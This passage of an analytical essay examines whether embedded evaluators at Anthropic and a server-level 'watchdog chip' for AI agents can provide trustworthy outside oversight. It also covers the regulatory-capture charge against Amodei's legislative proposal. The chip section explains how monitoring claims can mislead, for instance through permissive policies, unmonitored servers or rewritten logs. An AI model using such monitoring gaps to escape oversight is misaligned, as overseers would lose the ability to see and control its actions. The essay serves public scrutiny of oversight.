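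Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but companies can leave a voluntary scheme just when its findings become unwelcome.

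Evaluators paid by the company they check depend on it in another way. Anthropic will fund the consulting firm Accenture to test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

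### A watchdog chip under the same conditions

Nobody seems to have published an outside review of a company's Sentry installation. METR's difficulties would probably recur in such a review, because the company writes the policy, decides which servers get a chip and keeps the logs.

Suppose a company runs agents on 1,000 servers and announces that its watchdog chips recorded no violations in three months. The announcement would be true if the agents behaved perfectly. It would also be true if the chips' policy allowed almost everything, or if the company fitted chips to only 900 of the servers and ran its riskiest tests on the other 100.

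To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need the policy and every change to it, a list of every machine that runs agents, the alerts, and a record of how staff responded to them. The evaluator would also need permission to plant some forbidden actions and see whether the chip stopped them. The company could object that the policy reveals its defences and that the logs contain customers' data, and both objections would often be fair. It might then offer a summary, which would leave the evaluator in the same position as Jurkovic and colleagues.

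A chip could still make an evaluator's job easier. Later changes to Sentry's records can be detected, so the records are better evidence than a written description of monitoring. If the company gave an outsider a fingerprint of the log every day, the company could not rewrite last month's entries before an inspection without being detected. But the log would still have no entries for the 100 servers without a chip.

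The choice of evaluator could also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. If both deals go ahead, a subsidiary of Nvidia, which sells the watchdog chip, could be assessing how well Anthropic supervises its agents.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Outside evaluation has so far depended on voluntary commitments. Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators, and companies that signed a White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators for developers of the most advanced models. It would also let the government block risky training, and might make a company wait 60 to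 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

This would partly answer Gyges, because a company could no longer dismiss the evaluators at will. The power to block training matters for the same reason. METR can write that an assessment is far from adequate, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. A large company may welcome expensive rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, and few start-ups could match a $1 billion evaluation programme. A company that helps write the rules can also choose requirements it already meets. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments and has evaluators in its offices, so those parts of the plan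 would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that does neither.

Some critics who want stronger safety rules also distrust Anthropic's work on legislation. An earlier draft bill from the company leaked in October, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

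The charge fits other parts of the November plan less well. A government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's too, and a compulsory wait would hurt a leading laboratory more than a start-up without a frontier model. The plan targets frontier developers, so its effect on small companies would depend on how lawmakers defined "frontier". Whether the plan strengthened the regulator or helped industry capture it would depend even more on who chose the evaluators, who paid them, and whether Anthropic could still redact most of their best evidence.
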